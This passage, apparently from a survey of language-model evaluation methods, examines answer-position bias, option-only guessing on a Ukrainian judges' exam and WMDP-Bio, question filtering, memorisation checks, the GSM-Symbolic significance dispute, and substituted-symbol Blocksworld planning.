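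Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models favour certain positions or certain letters. When they reassigned the letters at random, so that B might label the last option, GPT-3.5's bias stayed nearly as strong. It almost disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters. A model trained on questions whose answer is always A might well learn to choose A, but a skewed answer key in the training data could not be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same data often preferred different letters.

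Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to find the best and worst option order for each question. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of common sense could range from 71.7% to 94.6%, depending on the orders chosen. Across five tests and two models, the gap between best and worst ranged from about 13 to about 75 percentage points. These gaps overstate a model's preference for particular answer positions, because a model that made a new random guess for each of the 24 orders of four options would almost always be right in at least one and wrong in another. It would show a gap of nearly 100 points without preferring any position. The gaps tended to be larger on tests where a model made more errors, although there were exceptions.

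### Where position still matters in 2026

Shuffling now makes hardly any difference to strong models that reason before answering. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used 1,037 questions from older versions of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original option order and 98.7% after a shuffle. Two small models each answered 25% to 30% of the questions correctly in one order but not the other, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. One of them lost 150 questions after the shuffle and gained 158. The paper takes this symmetry as a sign that the models were answering at random rather than favouring certain positions. The symmetry is weak evidence, because a shuffle moves about as many correct answers into a favoured position as out of it. The models also chose the five letters about equally often, which is stronger evidence.

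Position effects are easier to find in small models and in languages other than English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of moving every correct answer to one slot. For GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, scores for the best and worst slots differed by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. The small Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 points in English when the prompt included five worked examples. The paper found almost no gap in models that reasoned at length.

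Averaging over several orders can cancel a model's habit of choosing a particular slot. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B what would be most useful at home during a power failure. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in each slot. The model chose slot A every time and so gave four different answers. But when they averaged each option's probability over the four orders, "flashlights and extra batteries" came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. Each option had been in slot A once, so the remaining difference came from the options' content. Across four benchmarks, this averaging raised the compressed model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%.

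### Legal options without the question

A model may also be able to pick the right option from the content of the options, without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this option-only solvability on an examination for candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts. The state commission that selects judges published the questions and the answer key in July 2024. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 questions with four options each and named the dataset UA-JudgeExam.

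One question asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct option translates as "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one as "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase is in Ukraine's Civil Code, so a person who knows the code could reject the second without seeing the question.

In the blind version of the test, the model sees the four options, is told that they belong to a hidden legal question, and must choose the one most likely to be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was right 38.3% of the time. By comparison, choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and always choosing A scores 28.9% rather than 25% because the correct answers are spread slightly unevenly across the four letters.

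Ovcharov also tested whether searching the text of Ukrainian legislation could identify the correct options. The search singled out one option in 19.6% of the questions and was right in 65.1% of those. Its overall score was only 12.8%, below chance, because all the other questions counted as wrong. A program that used the search where it singled out an option and guessed at random elsewhere would score about 33%. Exact quotation is therefore a useful cue, and it might account for part of Haiku's result. Haiku was not clearly better on questions whose correct option is a quotation, but that comparison covered fewer than 200 questions.

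### Separating habit from content

A blind score above 25% can come from the content of the options or from a position habit that happens to suit the key. To separate them, Ovcharov moved the correct option to each of the four slots in turn. Let aⱼ be the model's accuracy, as a fraction, when the correct option is in slot j, and let qⱼ be the share of all its answers that go to slot j. If its choice does not depend on what the options say, moving the correct option does not affect the choice. The model is then right only when it happens to choose slot j, so

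aⱼ = qⱼ

Every answer goes to one of the four slots, so the four values of q add up to 1, and therefore

a_A + a_B + a_C + a_D = 1

The average accuracy is then 0.25, however strong the habit is. For example, a program that always prints A has accuracies of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the four accuracies sum to more than 1, the content of the options must have helped.

The table gives results for three models on 400 questions from a set that Ovcharov had already filtered to make blind guessing harder.

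| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average | 95% interval for the average | Best slot minus worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 0.271 | 0.239 to 0.304 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 0.357 | 0.325 to 0.389 | 0.528 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 0.502 | 0.461 to 0.542 | 0.085 |

Nova Pro, an Amazon model, has a moderate position bias, and its average accuracy is not clearly different from chance. Sonnet has the strongest bias of the three. It chose D 45% of the time and A less than 8%, and its accuracy was 65.0% when the answer was at D and 12.2% when it was at A. Both accuracies are higher than the rates at which it chose those positions, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 has almost no position bias and was right about half the time wherever the answer was.

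To interpret the sums, suppose a solver recognises the correct option on a share r of the questions and otherwise chooses slot j with probability hⱼ. Its accuracy when the correct option is in slot j is then r + (1 − r)hⱼ, and the four accuracies add up to 1 + 3r. On this assumption, GPT-5.6 recognises about 34% of the correct options and Sonnet about 14%. The true process is probably less clear-cut, since a solver can also improve its odds by ruling out one or two wrong options.

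A sum of exactly 1 would not prove that a model ignores the content. The content could lead the model to choose the correct option on some questions and an attractive wrong one on others, so that the two effects cancel.

Forcing every answer into every slot takes four runs. For the full filtered set, Ovcharov ran each question once in its original order and estimated what the habit alone would earn. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, chose A on 92% of the questions, C on 7%, D on 1% and B almost never. The correct option was at A in 29.0% of them, at B in 24.5%, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%. The expected score from habit is therefore

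0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

With unrounded figures it is 0.287, and Llama's actual blind score was 0.292, so nearly all of its apparent success came from choosing A. DeepSeek R1 scored lower, at 0.257, but its habit accounts for only 0.242 of that, so it got slightly more from the options than Llama did.

In this experiment, Sonnet chose the first position between 9% and 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers. It seems to avoid the position itself, whereas Zheng and colleagues had traced GPT-3.5's bias mostly to the letters.

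### What a shuffle does to each model

A random shuffle puts the correct option in each slot equally often, so the expected score is about the average of the model's accuracies with the correct option at A, B, C and D. Llama's score would fall from 0.292 to roughly 0.25. GPT-5.6's would stay near 0.50, because "perform minor everyday transactions" is as easy to recognise at D as at A. The shift in BBOB is similarly limited because it leaves a separable function separable.

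Shuffling also leaves the habit in place, so Sonnet would still favour D on a shuffled test, gaining points when the correct answer is there and losing them when it is not. The habit no longer helps on average, but it can still make the model miss questions that it would have got right in another order. Averaging over rotations, as Khan and colleagues did, also deals with this.

Recognising the right option is less clearly a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks and read samples of their written reasoning. Some answers relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed the question from ARC,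 a test of school science, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed several standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, builds on this distinction. It has models guess the hidden question, and another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. A model that picks the only drink in a list is using a shortcut, but reconstructing the question and answering it is less of a problem.

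The judges' examination falls somewhere in between. Rejecting "various everyday transactions" takes some knowledge of the Civil Code, which the examination is supposed to test. But a judge must also know which rule applies to the case, and a model that picks the right answer from the options alone has not needed to know this. Nobody has measured how well Ukrainian lawyers would do with only the options, so it is hard to say how unusual the models' results are.

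### Removing the questions that a model can guess

An evaluator can try to find and remove questions that are easy to guess from their options. Ovcharov gave Haiku only the options of each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the question if Haiku was right at least five times. Blind guessing would be right that often on 2.7% of questions. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, whereas blind guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one, so there was a clear group of questions to remove.

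The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 67.8%. Haiku's blind score on them was 20.4%, which is below chance because the filter kept the questions on which Haiku tended to prefer a wrong option. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. In November 2026 Ovcharov added more models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49.3%. Four of the 18 models other than Haiku (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet) were at least 8 points above the score their position habits would produce. The other 14 were within about 3 points of it.

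The filter helped somewhat even against the strong models. On a sample of 200 removed questions, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% blind, which implies a score of about 60% on the whole bank. Filtering therefore removed about a quarter of its advantage over chance. By the same calculation, it removed about two thirds of Sonnet's advantage and nearly all of DeepSeek R1's. A filter built with a small model seems to protect well against models that extract about as much information from the options as the small model does, and poorly against models that extract more. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test, but did not try this.

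Removing questions from a test can also change how hard it is. With the question visible, Nova Pro scored 73.9% on the removed questions and 58.0% on those that remained. Haiku scored 80.5% and 57.5%, while GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both sets. The experiment cannot distinguish whether the remaining questions are harder for weaker models or whether these models had relied on the options even when they could read the question. Shuffling the options avoids this problem because it keeps every question.

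Filtering also failed on a more general test, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Other researchers had filtered it into a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, partly because models could often choose correctly without the text. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option from the options alone. On unseen questions, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag had been harder for models that were only prompted with the options, but it evidently still contained patterns that a model could learn.

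### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The examination had been public for two years when Ovcharov tested it, so the strong models might have seen the questions in training. GPT-4o provides one check, because its training data reportedly end in October 2023, before the examination was published. Its blind score was only 1.2 points above its habit. This is consistent with the newer models having memorised the questions, but GPT-4o is also weaker than they are, so the comparison cannot show whether they did.

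A second check hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model cannot derive their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests they had seen some of the material. Neither model did better blind on the questions whose hidden option it could reproduce, but the uncertainty is large. For Gemini, the true difference could be anything from 20 points worse to 14 points better.

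The low rates are more convincing than that comparison. If Gemini had memorised 8.6% of the questions, answered all of those correctly and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 6 points above chance, but it actually scored 24 points above. However, Gemini may have memorised the correct option for a question without memorising the wrong ones. Ovcharov also did not run this check on GPT-5.6, which had the highest blind score.

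Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found similar evidence in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another. They deleted the nouns from the items and measured how much of its performance each of eight models kept. To rule out memorisation, they used new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. All eight models kept more of their performance on new items in the style of an older benchmark than on new items written to avoid that benchmark's known cues. A cue can therefore help a model on items it has never seen.

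### Rewriting the wrong options

Another repair is to replace the wrong options with more convincing ones. Ovcharov used correct answers to other questions in the same field of law, matched by type and length, so all four options were real legal statements. Sonnet's blind score on about 200 questions fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question visible fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

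The new blind score is below chance, so the options still carry information about the answer, but that information now misleads the model. One reason is that the three borrowed options resembled one another, which made the correct one stand out. Ovcharov considers the new version as exploitable as the old, because an adversary could invert the model's choices, but with four options inversion gains little. A program that picked at random from the three options Sonnet did not choose would score (1 − 0.168)/3, or about 28%. It could do better only if it had learned that the correct option is now the one that stands out. The rewritten test is biased against Sonnet's way of choosing, but it is harder to exploit than the original.

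Wrong options written by a model have a different risk, which is that the model may find it easier to spot options it wrote itself. When Sonnet wrote them for 113 questions, its blind score was 38.1%, against 27.4% with the examiners' versions, though the difference could be chance. Chandak and colleagues give further reason for caution. MMLU-Pro extends the four options of MMLU to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additions. Their small model scored 39% from the options alone on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

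### Options that point into the question

On LEXam, a set of examination questions from Swiss law faculties, the blind score was already close to chance without any repair. Its 1,655 four-option questions each list numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i und iii" (i and iii). Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet these options without the questions, and both scored 22.8%, where chance is 25%. With the questions, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

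The option "i und iii" has no legal content of its own for a model to recognise. Shuffling is also safe here, since the options refer to the question and not to each other, unlike the "both a) and b)" options in LegalBench.PT. The combinations could still, in principle, help give away the answer. If statement i appears in three of the four options, a test-taker might guess that it is true. Neither model gained from such patterns on LEXam, but an evaluator would have to check for them in each new test. The format also limits what a test can ask, and the evidence that it prevents the problem comes from a single benchmark.

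### A test of dangerous knowledge

Questions that a model can answer from the options alone can also distort tests of whether it knows something dangerous. WMDP-Bio is a public four-option test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether removing such material from the training data leaves a model ignorant of the subject. If the model can guess answers from the options, the test will overstate how much it still knows.

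Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so option length is a much stronger cue there than any equally simple cue in the judges' examination. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. One of them had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so its score probably did not depend on memorising the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The table shows the accuracy of two models they trained from scratch, one on all the data and one after strict filtering of the biology material.

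| Training data | All questions | Questions all three models answered blind | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Difference | 12.9 points | 24.2 points | 8.5 points |

The filtered model is closer to chance on the robust subset, as expected if the removed questions had inflated its score. But the two models differ most on the removed questions. If answering these depended only on cues such as length, training on less biology should have made little difference. Many of them probably required some biological knowledge, even to answer from the options alone. By removing them, O'Brien and colleagues reduced the influence of superficial cues but also discarded the questions that best separated the two models.

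The robust subset probably has the same weakness as the filtered judges' examination. It excludes the questions whose answers three models from 2024 and 2025 could all guess, but a stronger model may still guess many of the remaining answers. An evaluator who uses the subset for a new model should therefore first test that model without showing it the questions.

### Taking the options away

Withholding the options from the model removes both position habits and recognisable options. O'Brien and colleagues made a second version of WMDP-Bio, with 1,076 questions, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those about which option is worst. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

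However, comparing probabilities may be a poor measure of what a model can answer. Chandak and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program's marking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The probability method scored 0.07. Ordinary multiple choice was also low, at 0.26, mostly because the model picked correct options for problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

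Their alternative, answer matching, has the model write its own answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer. Even a small model made this comparison almost perfectly on MATH, with an agreement of 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, recent models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Several models also ranked differently under the two formats, so the choice of format can affect which model looks best.

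Answer matching does not suit questions that depend on their options to show what kind of answer is wanted, or that have several correct answers. Excluding these cut the two datasets by more than half, and the remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics. A model might also get undeserved marks from the model grading it, for example by giving several answers at once, but Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They suggest reporting multiple-choice results as well, so that a high score only on answer matching would raise suspicion.

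Free answers also make the task harder, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one, even for someone who knows the subject well. Scores on the usable part of GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed. Some of that fall must come from losing shortcuts, but human marking can only confirm that the free answers were wrong, not whether the lost shortcuts or the harder task caused the fall. Shuffling avoids this added difficulty because it keeps the same options, but GPT-5.6 can still answer half of the filtered judges' examination without the questions.

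## GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers in school mathematics problems

A model cannot favour an answer position when a question has no answer options, but it may still remember the answer. This is an obvious risk with the word problems in GSM8K, because the set is popular and its 1,319 test questions never change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates that could repeat the same question with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 22 did worse on the new versions. The paper suggested that the models were copying solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers were still arguing about the results in 2026, and the argument matters for any test that changes the answer along with the question.

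### One template and two draws

In one GSM8K question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from it has variables for Sophie's name, for the relative (a nephew, cousin or brother) and for the numbers. The blocks, animals and rings each range from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500, and the answer from 85 to 200. A condition ties them together:

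blocks + animals + rings + answer = total

In other templates, conditions ensure that divisions leave no remainder, so that the answer is a whole number. The table shows the original question and two draws. The first is a real draw quoted in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), a re-evaluation of the benchmark. The second is invented to fit the ranges.

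| | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Sophie) | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| First draw (Valeria) | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Second draw | 12 | 6 | 24 | 150 | 108 |

This template allows roughly 100 million combinations of numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 versions of each template and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 test sets, each with one version of every template. They checked ten versions per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

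### A new number makes a new problem

Changing Sophie to Valeria is a relabelling that anyone can reverse, and the answer stays the same. An evaluator who kept the old numbers could restore those too, but changing them also changes the answer, here from 14 to 90. The evaluator can't convert 90 back to 14 without having solved both problems, because only then is it known that the answers differ by 76. After a shuffle of answer options, by contrast, the evaluator can translate a model's letter into the original lettering without knowing which option is correct.

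A wrong answer to the new question has no counterpart in the old one either. Długosz and colleagues quote an answer from a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which added Valeria's 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and reported an error in the problem. The model could also have reversed the subtraction in the question about Sophie's toys, but the addition error is specific to these numbers. Drawing new numbers is therefore more like picking another function from the same family, which may be harder to solve, than like shifting a test function.

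The new numbers make a memorised answer of 14 useless but leave the wording and the solution path unchanged. A program that recognises the question by the words "bouncy balls" and subtracts the first three numbers from the fourth gets all 100 million versions right, although it cannot solve any other problem. Models have many chances to learn such recipes because public training sets contain millions of school problems generated from templates. GSM1K, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, is a better check for such recipes because its questions do not come from the old templates.

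### What Mirzadeh and colleagues found

Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their solutions step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The last two columns are for templates with added clauses that were either needed for the solution or irrelevant to it.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
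|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied between the 50 test sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst were about 15 points apart. Scores stayed closer to the original result when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.

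The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In ordinary school problems nearly every number is needed, so a solver can do well by finding a use for all of them. This shortcut still works when the numbers change, but it can produce a wrong answer when a clause adds a number that isn't needed.

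Some of these clauses may also have made the questions ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the price, but a careful reader could wonder why the question mentions it. Scores from human readers would help show how much of the drop comes from such wording.

### The dispute over significance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the spread between test sets was not unusual. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 unrelated questions, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart, more than the gap Mirzadeh and colleagues found remarkable in Phi-3.5-mini.

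The drop from the original questions was harder to judge. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores. For Phi-3.5-mini, the new scores have a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.38/√50, or about 0.5. The drop of 5.9 points is then about twelve standard errors, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the original score of 88 comes from only 100 questions, so it has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the drop is less than twice that.

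Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which accounts for both sources of error. Only three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the new versions, and one was significantly better. They then tested seven models together, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 with the largest model in each family, p = 0.078 with the smallest). Every model was significantly worse with irrelevant clauses, so the objection does not apply to that result.

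In an appendix to the published paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that most of the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that a solver that understands a problem should get it right whatever names appear in it, and one that doesn't should always get it wrong, so an ideal reasoner's score would hardly vary. They showed that Gemma2-9b does not behave this way even when only the names change. This is fair evidence of inconsistency, but it does not establish the disputed claim that new numbers lower the average score.

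Two of the four significant differences may also come from a mistake in the original results table. For both Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, the table lists the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as for the model's instruction-tuned variant. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. They suggest that updated model files or small details of the prompt may explain differences from the published results, but copied rows would be a simpler explanation for these two models.

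### Pairing each question with its own versions

Fisher's test also has a weakness. It treats the original questions and the new versions as unrelated samples, but each original has 50 versions with the same wording and solution path. If a template is easy for a model, the original and its versions will all tend to be easy. Comparing results within each template removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

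Suppose a model is tested on 100 templates. It gets 70 right in every version, including the original, and 10 wrong in every version. On each of the other 20, it gets half of the new versions right, and it happens to get 15 of the 20 originals right. It scores 85 on the original questions and averages 80 on the new sets. The size of the error bar on this 5-point drop depends on the method used to calculate it.

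| Method | Standard error | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test, with the original score taken as exact | 0.3 points | 16 |
| Two unrelated samples | 3.6 points | 1.4 |
| Paired by template | 2.2 points | 2.3 |

The t-test underestimates chance variation because it leaves out the luck involved in getting 15 of the 20 uncertain originals right. Treating the samples as unrelated overestimates it, because it counts all 100 templates as a source of variation when only 20 of them vary. The paired method calculates the standard error from the 100 differences between each original's score and the average score of its versions. In this example, this makes a borderline drop significant.

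Drawing thousands more versions of each template would barely reduce the paired error, because there would still be only one original per template. Adding more templates, each with its own original, would reduce it. The usual formulas also produce error bars that are too small for benchmarks like this one, with fewer than a few hundred items, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025).

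Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the original open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and analysed the results by template. Their statistical model for the probability p of a correct answer is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, u is how easy the template is for that language model, and b is the effect of the new names and numbers. Repeating the analysis 2,000 times on random selections of whole templates gave the uncertainty in b.

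Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when tested individually. After correcting for the 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The other models may still have been affected, since 19 of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, by about 5 points on average. These results aren't independent, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 original problems. Still, a small general drop on these templates seems more likely than none.

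### Larger numbers and different prompts

The toy template shows one possible cause of a general drop. Its answers start at 85, so it can never produce the original answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three additions and subtractions right with the template's number ranges and with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimates were 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ones, a gap nearly as large as its whole drop on the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they were 98.2% and 99.0%.

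Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But at those rates, the chance of getting every calculation right in a four-step solution is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions, so arithmetic could account for around 2 of the 7.9 points this model lost.

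Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the new versions are generally larger. To measure the effect, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which gives 5.1 for Sophie's toys and 7.4 for Valeria's, and included this sum in the statistical model. Large numbers significantly reduced accuracy in four of the eight affected models, and the drop on new versions was no longer significant in four. In some cases the estimate barely changed. For Gemma-2b, the new versions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.42 before the adjustment and by 0.49 after it. Number size evidently explains part of the drop in some models, but the loss of significance does not show that it explains the whole drop.

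They also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. Two used plainer or more structured worked solutions in English, and two asked for a Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the new versions. Asterisks mark changes that were significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Original prompt | Plain English | Structured English | Plain code | Structured code |
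|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3* | −8.0* | −17.0* | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6* | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4* | −2.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0* | −10.1* | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9* | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9* | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6* | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2* | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −8.5* | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |

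Five of the eight models had no significant drop under any of the four alternatives. Some of this was to be expected, because choosing models for their significant drops favours those whose first drop was large partly by chance. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% and 16% with the two English formats, often because it gave no answer, so those two results are weak evidence about the effect of new numbers.

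The code prompts control for difficulty by removing the arithmetic and leaving the rest of the problem. The clearest case is Phi-2, whose accuracy on new versions rose from 40% to about 65% with code, while its score on the originals stayed just above 60%. It could evidently set up the new problems but not calculate the answers, and Długosz and colleagues attribute its drop on the new versions to weak arithmetic.

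Number size explains only a small part of why Phi-2 calculated so much better on the original numbers, since the drop remained large and significant after adjusting for it. Phi-2 may also have seen the original calculations in training. The code prompt cannot rule this out, because it removes the need to calculate, so remembering a calculation would no longer help the model.

For the other models, Długosz and colleagues propose different causes. Gemma-2b seems to lose track of which number belongs to which object, and a structured layout helps it. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was patterns learned from training data. These diagnoses are tentative because each is based on one model's responses to a few prompts.

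### Harder draws and newer models

Random draws may miss the versions that are hardest for a model. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches for those versions by changing one variable at a time and keeping the draws on which the model's response is least similar to its correct responses to the same template. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% below its GSM8K result on versions found this way and 2.2% below it on random draws. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%.

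Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the drops may reflect reliance on superficial cues and possible contamination. This is harder to establish because the search selects difficult versions. Like the search for the worst order of answer options, it can also pick out mistakes that follow no pattern, so it is better suited to finding out how badly a model can fail than to detecting a shortcut.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of some GSM-Symbolic templates that it had got wrong, then tested it on other templates. Its accuracy rose from 69% to as much as 83%. The model may have become better at mathematics or just more used to this kind of question. Changing the numbers alone cannot show which, because the kind of question stays the same.

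Template tests have since spread to harder material. Mondorf and colleagues also used templates for finance and engineering problems, and *VAR-MATH* (2025) converts problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME into templates. Competition problems take more work to convert because somebody has to derive a formula for the answer and check it by hand.

On school problems, Długosz and colleagues reran only the smaller open models from the original experiment, so their results do not show how newer models would do. The strongest models of 2024 already showed little sign of an effect. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, o1-mini gained 1.5, and o1-preview lost 3.3, or about three questions in a hundred. Changing the numbers in school problems is therefore unlikely to cause a large drop in the much stronger models of 2026, although none of these experiments tested them on such problems.

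Newer models have had trouble with other kinds of change. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the wording of six multiple-choice tests, one of them in mathematics. Depending on the kind of alteration, scores fell by an average of 0.4% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% to 9.3% for GPT-5, with wide uncertainty. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,473 problems with increasingly severe alterations. Accuracy stayed fairly high until the most severe level, where o4-mini scored 65%, down from 98% on the unaltered problems. That level included problems with impossible premises, and all four models failed almost all of those. New draws from a template would not expose a solver that assumes every problem has an answer, because the template's conditions guarantee one.

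## Puzzles and plans in substituted symbols: when decoding becomes part of the test

Replacing the words or letters of a problem one for one keeps the problem and its solution, so an evaluator can convert any attempt, right or wrong, back to the original symbols. This makes substitution more like BBOB's shifts and rotations than like drawing new numbers, which changes the problem. An optimisation algorithm only submits points and receives values, so a shift gives it no extra work, but a language model has to read the substituted text, which may be hard in itself.

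### Blocksworld with misleading names

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 600 Blocksworld problems. Each prompt states what every action requires and what it changes, and a program checks the model's plan against these rules.

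The prompt contains all the rules, but familiar words such as "stack" might let a model assemble a plausible plan from what it has read about blocks, without applying them. To remove this possible shortcut, PlanBench includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. The version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld, and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prints its rules.

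Suppose block a is on block b, b is on the table, and the goal is to put b on a. In the Mystery version, the starting facts are "object a craves object b", "planet object b", "province object a" and "harmony", and the goal is "object b craves object a". The same plan solves both versions.

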